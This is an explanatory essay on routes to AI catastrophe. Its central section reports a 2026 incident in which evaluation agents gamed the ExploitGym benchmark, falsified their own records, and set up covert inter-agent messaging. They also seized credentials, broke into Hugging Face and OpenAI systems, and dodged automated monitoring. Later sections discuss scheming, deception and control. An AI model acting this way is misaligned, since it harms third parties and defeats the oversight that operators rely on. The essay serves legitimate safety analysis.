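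Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

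Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that improves a numerical score step by step. As the networks grew, variance came to make up most of the remaining error. They conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

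A model can score as more incoherent on this measure because it has improved. On the software tasks, each unit test counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the error is the squared distance from 1.

| Share of attempts that pass | Total error | Part from bias | Part from variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

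For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90 percent of the time therefore scores as highly incoherent only because its few failures are unlike its usual behaviour. This makes high incoherence in a capable model weak evidence that the model has no goals. It does not undermine the result about longer reasoning, because the longer attempts were no more accurate than the shorter ones.

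The measure also compares separate attempts, but a single attempt could cause a catastrophe. If a model behaves well in 49 attempts out of 50 and very persistently pursues a harmful plan in the other, almost all of its error is variance, even though people would still face a determined opponent in that attempt. Hägele and colleagues' results are evidence about how often we should expect such an attempt, but not about how single-minded the model would be during it.

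### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI meant the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another.

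The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

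Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The instructions required each agent to use only the specified flaw, and using any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill and used a passing score as a proxy for it. If an agent had given up on an impossible task, OpenAI would have learned what it wanted to know. Instead, many of the agents looked for ways to pass without the skill, which is typical specification gaming.

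Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours. They had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. METR believes that submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their records and disqualify cheats, so they spent the next several days trying to get round that check.

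If the agents had known how weak the scoring was, the episode might have ended as an inflated benchmark result. But they believed in a safeguard that did not exist, so they looked for ways to control the evaluation itself, and that search took them beyond the resources OpenAI had provided. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by closing each loophole they find, but this also gives an agent that is still pursuing the score a reason to look for more access.

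### What the agents gained

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators, and one of these gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents set up rules for who could change shared tools and for vetoing one another's plans. Some of their projects aimed to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to break, to learn how the scorer worked, and to falsify the records of their own actions.

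The agents also gained access to the internet and to a computer that another company's customer was renting. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for information about ExploitGym. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private datasets. In one case, they changed a private code repository and asked for the change to be merged into the main code, but the request was closed and the change did not reach production.

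The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They obtained administrator access to the software service they had been using for messages. On 19 July, after the period that METR examined, they gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

In Carlsmith's terms this is misaligned power-seeking, because the agents, in trying to pass, took access that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

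### Two accounts of why they did it

In July, Fortune (2026) described the intrusion as a search through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let the models pass the test. It also reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI's August report gives the same account, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. It classes the theft of a solution as another form of reward hacking.

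METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. It had AI agents analyse the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one gave.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Source code of the scorer, information about it or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
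| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted other agents' records to learn how the scorer had treated them.

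The rest of the evidence favours METR's reading. Agents that could already produce the right flag had little use for an answer key, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. They thought they lacked a way to make the flag look honestly earned. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to mislead the evaluator by erasing or tampering with records, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

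The difference could still matter for predicting what such agents would do next. An agent that wants an answer can stop when it gets the answer, but one that wants to control its own evaluation may have no natural stopping point, because it can't be sure that it has fooled the scorer. It is like Bostrom's AI that keeps checking whether it has made exactly a million paperclips.

Both accounts rely on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not match what drove their actions. There is some reason to trust that writing here, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which gives them less cause to disguise it, and these agents wrote openly about tricking the scorer. But METR found that at least 7 percent of the records it examined contained small tests in which agents had disguised their own actions. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved,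 to read about 1,300 very long records. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that its summaries may have been too charitable.

The agents' actions are clearer than their motives. They took credentials and gained control of other people's computers, and a security team would have had to stop them whatever their main motive was. Motive matters more to developers, who want to know what to change in training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. It also reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The behaviour is therefore not confined to one model, but the reports don't show how common it is without a count of all the runs.

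### Which route the incident illustrates

Under the power test, we imagine the agents limited to what OpenAI had given them. They could then have failed their tasks or submitted a counterfeit flag. A counterfeit flag would have done some direct harm by misleading OpenAI about how dangerous its models were, but it would not have affected Hugging Face. The harm to Hugging Face therefore came through acquired power.

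The goal-swap test involves considering whether agents with other goals would have done the same. OpenAI's report suggests that they might have, since it describes agents whose very different goals each gave them a reason to seek more access than they had. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the restrictions on internet access. A few days later, agents that needed a missing protein file asked other agents for it and used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it. Another training task required an agent to set the time on a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so, so the agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time that way.

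This is the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale, but the cases are not independent evidence for it. The agents came from one company, and some of the training rewarded this behaviour. The agent in the social media case was rewarded for completing the task, which reinforced the means as well as the result. OpenAI found that such probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the research model, and cheating in general rose over the runs involved. An agent trained this way might seek access out of habit, without working out each time that access would help.

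OpenAI's review could not show whether probing increased because training reinforced it, because the model was becoming more capable, or both. The review looked back at training that had already taken place, and it had no comparison model trained the same way without rewards for such behaviour. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about causes because its researchers changed one thing at a time, while the OpenAI incident shows how far the behaviour can go outside a planned experiment.

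The incident also departs from the usual picture of power-seeking, because Bostrom and Omohundro expected agents to protect their own existence and many of these agents gave it up. To find out how the scorer worked, an agent sometimes had to risk crashing its own run or failing its own task, and agents with little time left volunteered or gave in to pressure from others. One agent nearing its limit passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. This fits Bostrom's remark that an AI might not try to survive if it expected a successor to have a similar goal. Resources mattered more to the agents than survival, perhaps because many copies of the same model could carry on the work.

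METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did. One agent refused to join because it judged the attack malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto, though it was already using a computer that the agents had hacked. Thorstad argues that an agent with several values will often reject a useful means that conflicts with them, and these agents sometimes did so. But none of the agents told a human what was happening, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it.

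The incident also complicates the conclusion of Hägele and colleagues. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the message board were at most about 6 percent of them. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join. A measure that compared whole runs would find high variance, because agents running on the same model behaved very differently. Yet those that joined worked towards a shared aim for days, even as they made mistakes, argued, lost track of who was who and sometimes crashed their own runs.

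### How it ended

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was under way. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and some of them noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

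Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity in its systems. It then stopped the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and cut off the services the models had misused. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work on that family of research models, though six days later it found and shut down one more version.

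Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced it to agents using the software service to communicate and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

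Carlsmith's distinction between accidents and adversaries helps explain why the July repair failed. OpenAI fixed the weakness that agents had used, as an engineer would after an accident, and replaced the service with a copy that held none of their old messages. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way to use it as a message board. They had the same model, the same kind of impossible task and the same reason to look for help as the earlier agents, and the repair had changed none of these. They weren't defending the old board, which most of them had probably never seen.

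The power that the agents gained could also outlast them. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service. Shutting down the earlier agents had not taken back what they had acquired, so the later agents didn't have to repeat their work.

Still, people regained control within days, mostly by ordinary means such as revoking credentials, rebuilding servers and switching off models. The agents had no leverage over the companies that ran them, and nobody depended on them as people depend on the companies in Critch's production web. The agents mostly tried to hide from automated checks and showed only rare and weak signs of intending to hide from people. An agent that understood that people were its main obstacle would have been much harder to find.

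OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments to test how much the setting contributed. The tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the company used the instructions and software that surround its public products. It also found that its system for reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it tested. These are the company's own results on an evaluation it built after the event. If they hold up, fairly simple measures can greatly reduce this kind of power-seeking. But even a hundredfold reduction could still leave some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI had.

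## Which route researchers think is likelier

The agents in the Hugging Face incident sought power, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have to rely on their own judgment about which route is more dangerous. Their answers are hard to compare because some describe which scenarios people have written about, some say which scenario would be likeliest if a catastrophe happened, and others estimate whether one will happen at all.

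### Sorting the published scenarios

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 review by members of DeepMind's safety team, sorts well-known scenarios by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The cause is specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or complicated interactions among many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

Five of the scenarios combine both causes with misaligned power-seeking: Carlsmith's, Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems, and those of the researchers Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. In Cotra's, a company uses human feedback to train one model on a wide range of tasks. The model learns how its training works and what its evaluators look for, and finds that it can score better by misleading them while appearing to share their aims. The company later uses many copies of it to do research,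 which gives the copies the means to take control. Shah treats training as a search through possible programs that favours those that approximate planning, because planning helps with most tasks. If such a program judges its plans by a measure that keeps rising with more resources, it will prefer plans that first take resources from people.

In other scenarios, only one of the causes leads to power-seeking. In a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues, an advanced agent learns to interfere with whatever supplies its reward, and it can always make its control of the reward a little more secure by using more energy. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does, so that the methods for controlling it fail just as it becomes dangerous. Christiano's "whimper" and Critch's "production web" are scenarios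 of direct harm from misspecified goals.

The team then agreed that, if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the most likely scenario would be much like Cotra's. In this scenario, companies scale up present methods, and a system that plans towards the wrong goal emerges, mostly through goal misgeneralization. The system seeks power and hides this from its developers, and society responds too weakly to the warning signs.

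This is good evidence of what safety researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of what is likely. The five scenarios are not independent, since their writers read one another's work, and Shah's first appeared publicly in the team's own literature review. The team also chose to cover popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, leaving out those in which people make poor decisions about how to use AI. It acknowledged that it had done little analysis of cases with many interacting systems. Much of the worry about granted power concerns these two areas, so the team's coverage favours technical causes.

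### The argument about extra assumptions

In the discussion beneath the review, one critic was surprised that people considered deliberate deception by a power-seeking AI the most probable failure. The critic thought Christiano's whimper looked much more like the default outcome, because training on human feedback already rewards actions that deceive people, whether or not the system plans anything. The power-seeking story also assumes that an AI reasons about consequences, discovers that power is useful and decides to deceive people to get it. The critic argued that a simpler story, in which disaster happens without those assumptions, should naively be considered more probable. The critic still found the power-seeking story plausible enough to make building such an AI unacceptable without near certainty that that outcome would be avoided.

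One of the review's co-authors, who was not speaking for the others, replied that the story of doom with the fewest assumptions is that doom happens, which doesn't help anyone prevent it. The co-author said a detail added to the story should cover most of the probability and suggest something to do, and thought deliberate deception met both conditions. An AI that deliberately deceives people must in some sense know that they wouldn't approve, and researchers might find a way to extract that knowledge.

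The co-author guessed that an existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI was about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. The main reason is that people can switch off a data centre. If an AI has a goal its operators would hate but never considers misleading them, many of its plans will involve asking people for help, and these requests will reveal the goal. To avoid being stopped, it must either deceive them or be so powerful that their opposition no longer matters. The co-author expected AI systems to be capable of deception well before they were powerful enough to ignore people.

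The critic suspected that the co-author had a different view of how much ability an AI needs to disempower humanity. The critic thought it might not need very much. Faced with a bad law, one person might organise a small campus protest, while another would find the official responsible for carrying it out and make a case to them directly. An AI that surpassed the second person by as much as the second surpasses the first might be capable enough, particularly if it were cheap to copy. The co-author roughly agreed but didn't see how this was relevant to the dispute.

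The critic and the co-author also disagreed about whether a deceptive AI would explicitly plan its deception. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, or behave better when watched without thinking about it. The critic expected training to produce similar habits in AI, so researchers searching a system's reasoning for a plan to deceive might find nothing. The co-author replied that "explicit" need not mean conscious, and that it was enough for the system at some point to compute a reason to prefer the deceptive action and then act on it. The critic objected that capable systems save effort by never considering most alternatives, so they may never make that comparison. Both agreed that this point wasn't central.

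The argument from fewer assumptions is only partly right. A story is never more probable than a vaguer story that includes it, but the whimper doesn't include the power-seeking story, so this rule can't show which is likelier. The whimper could require fewer steps and still be less likely, if people can usually notice and correct faulty systems that don't try to evade correction. The co-author's 20 to 1 estimate depends on people being able to do this.

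### Deception and power-seeking are different things

The 20 to 1 estimate is about deception, not power-seeking. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera misled the person scoring it, but gained nothing except a better score. An AI that openly refused to give up control of a weapons system would be seeking power without deceiving anyone. Under the co-author's broad meaning of "explicit", the estimate would also include some versions of the whimper, such as one where an AI investment adviser computes that a false report will please its clients more than a true one.

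Another commenter similarly argued that a language model that wanted to deceive everyone it talked to would deceive many people, but without some larger aim seemed to pose no further danger. The critic replied that companies will let AI run large parts of the world because this is profitable, and that the market will then favour systems whose deception gains them power, whether or not the systems intend this. The commenter concluded that specification gaming alone could cause an existential catastrophe if society were organised badly enough.

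In a separate discussion of how to control untrustworthy AI, a researcher gave a much more even split, attributing about half the existential risk from misalignment to scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. The other half came from failures such as the whimper and sudden breakdowns in systems that had been pursuing something closely tied to their reward. Good control measures would shift the split toward failures that people don't understand, because they would prevent more of the scheming.

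An estimate of the split also depends on which safeguards the researcher assumes. If catastrophes with deception were 20 times as likely as those without, and researchers found a method that prevented 95 percent of the first kind and none of the second, the two would become equally likely and the total risk would fall by about 90 percent. Two researchers who agree about how AI systems behave could therefore give very different odds if only one of them expects such a method to work.

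### How researchers divided the risk in one survey

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions in August 2020 to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation.

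| Scenario in the survey | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence |
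| War | AI worsens a war between people, who cause the catastrophe deliberately |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answers for the five named scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. These figures need not add up to 100, because each is the middle answer to a different question. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Nearly two thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less, while every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for a random answer, to 6, for the kind of certainty one has about a fair die.

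The survey therefore gives little support to the view that power-seeking is clearly the main danger. But its wording also made the whimper harder to choose. That scenario, about easily measured goals, excluded any case in which either of the first two also occurred. If society slowly handed over control and influence-seeking systems then took the rest, the case counted under the second scenario, even though the slow handover had made it possible. The whimper also involved losing only "some" influence, so respondents might doubt that it was bad enough to be existential.

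The meaning of "due to AI" was also unclear. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases, but conceded that they should have made this clear. They regard the results as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible.

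The respondents had chosen to work on the problem, and about 69 percent said they had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI since entering the field. This doesn't show that they had come to think it unlikely in itself, since they may have decided that something else would happen first. Another researcher discounts the popularity of the whimper because he or she suspects that people find it plausible partly because it resembles ordinary life. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptic offers three objections to treating the whimper as likely enough to worry about, but considers none decisive.

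### Estimates of whether a catastrophe will happen

Much larger surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is at all. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI experts, 2,778 machine learning researchers responded. The median respondent put the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, at 5 percent. When the question was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, the median was 10 percent. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because anything that fits the second description also fits the first.

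The gap between the answers to the two questions may reflect differences between the groups who answered them, or the mention of losing control may have brought a vivid danger to mind. Neither question distinguishes an AI taking control from people giving it away, so the answers don't show which route researchers think is likelier.

Estimates also depend on who answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of 550 people that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran between 2012 and 2014. The article reports that people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave estimates of about 20 percent, while ordinary technical researchers gave about 7 percent. It also warns that people who think the whole issue is silly may not return such a survey.

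Carlsmith's report estimates the probability of catastrophe through the power-seeking route specifically. He breaks the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and have strategic awareness | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
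| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith treated this as something of a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without meeting every premise, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes in the premises' probabilities can account for a rise of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings the product to 12 percent.

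Some critics suspect that estimates of this kind are too low because they split a claim into many steps, a worry they call the multiple-stage fallacy. An estimator may feel obliged to doubt each step a little, and multiplying the lowered probabilities then makes the result too low. Conversely, a fluent story can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for rough probabilities on imprecisely defined claims, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible".

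Carlsmith's 10 percent estimate doesn't show which route is likelier, because he gives no comparable estimate for catastrophes without power-seeking. Someone could accept his estimate and still believe that gradual disempowerment is twice as probable. He judges power-seeking the most salient route because of the argument about containment, not because of the probabilities he multiplied to reach 10 percent.

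### Recent disagreement about power-seeking

Yudkowsky and Soares take the strongest position, arguing in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of their arguments compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that training would likewise produce goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would have little reason to spare us. Christiano has questioned this comparison and suggested another. He thinks that if careful and friendly people kept breeding humans for friendliness, the method would plausibly keep working until far beyond present human abilities. Readers who find this convincing have asked what remains of the book's argument about training.

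*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position in between. An image classifier works very differently from human sight and can be fooled by a change no person would notice, but it may still be reliable enough to use on unfamiliar pictures. An AI with alien motives might similarly behave well enough. The paper is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI with such motives to turn down chances to gain power over people.

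Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, for definitive proof. He argued that people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong, and how hard it is to predict from first principles what a system will do after training on millions of environments.

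Amodei criticises certainty, so his argument does not favour direct harm over power-seeking. The "whimper" scenario of direct harm also sounds neat, and it relies on assumptions about voters, regulators and markets that nobody can test in advance. Someone who applied his advice consistently would become less sure of both routes, and might reasonably end up close to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found the evidence insufficient.

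### What counts as power

Part of the disagreement is about definitions and would remain even if everyone expected the same events. In their review, DeepMind's researchers count an AI as power-seeking only if it seeks power as a means to something else. A looser definition also includes taking land, metal or air to use as raw material. A still looser one adds power that people handed over and can no longer take back. The loosest would count any power an AI uses, including the power to run a grid under supervision. The table applies these definitions to eight scenarios, and each definition includes the ones to its left.

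| Scenario | Power sought as a means | Also matter taken as raw material | Also granted power that people cannot take back | Also any granted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Influence-seeking systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotra's deceptive model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that strips farmland but would not resist shutdown | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
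| Production web that uses up water and oxygen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whimper | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grid failure that sets off a nuclear war | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total out of eight | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Some of these entries are open to argument. The machine on the farmland does harm through acquired power, but it takes the land for its materials or space, not to gain leverage. The production web could move into the first column once its companies defended themselves. The totals also ignore how likely each story is, and three likely stories would matter more than five unlikely ones.

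The 2021 survey gives rough probabilities for such a count. The average answer was between 15 and 18 percent for each named scenario and 25 percent for "other". If we use 15 percent for each named scenario, the total including "other" is 100 percent. The single hostile AI and the influence-seeking systems then account for 30 percent of all the risk, and for two thirds of the 45 percent that involves misaligned AI. If power that people grant and cannot take back also counts as acquired power, the whimper is included too, and the share of the misaligned-AI risk rises from two thirds to all of it, although the respondents' estimates have not changed.

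Whether the whimper counts as power-seeking may affect whether it would be a catastrophe at all. One commenter on an overview of threat models argued that easily measured goals could not cause an existential catastrophe unless the systems also sought power. In the commenter's view, a system can become indispensable without causing disaster if people can still repair it. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but YouTube was able to change its recommendations when maximizing clicks proved to be a bad target. Someone replying to the comment agreed that misaligned power-seeking was the main way such problems become permanent. Without it, they thought, AI that could not help with hard-to-measure goals would be a missed opportunity, like a failing school system.

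The critic who defended the whimper scenario answered a similar point elsewhere. If an AI-run company began to use up too much oxygen at an early stage, the public would protest, people would sue, and governments would have plenty of time to regulate. But once AI systems in practice controlled the media and the government, they would decide the matter by negotiating with one another, and what people said would count only if some of the systems cared about it. On this view, YouTube could change course because people still ran it, and its users, advertisers and regulators could still see what was wrong.

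The disagreement is over a factual question, whether people can lose the ability to correct AI systems when none of those systems is trying to take it from them. Researchers who think this can't happen will expect every lasting catastrophe to involve power-seeking, even under DeepMind's narrow definition. If it can happen, it also matters how much control people have already handed over, which no test of an AI's motives would reveal.
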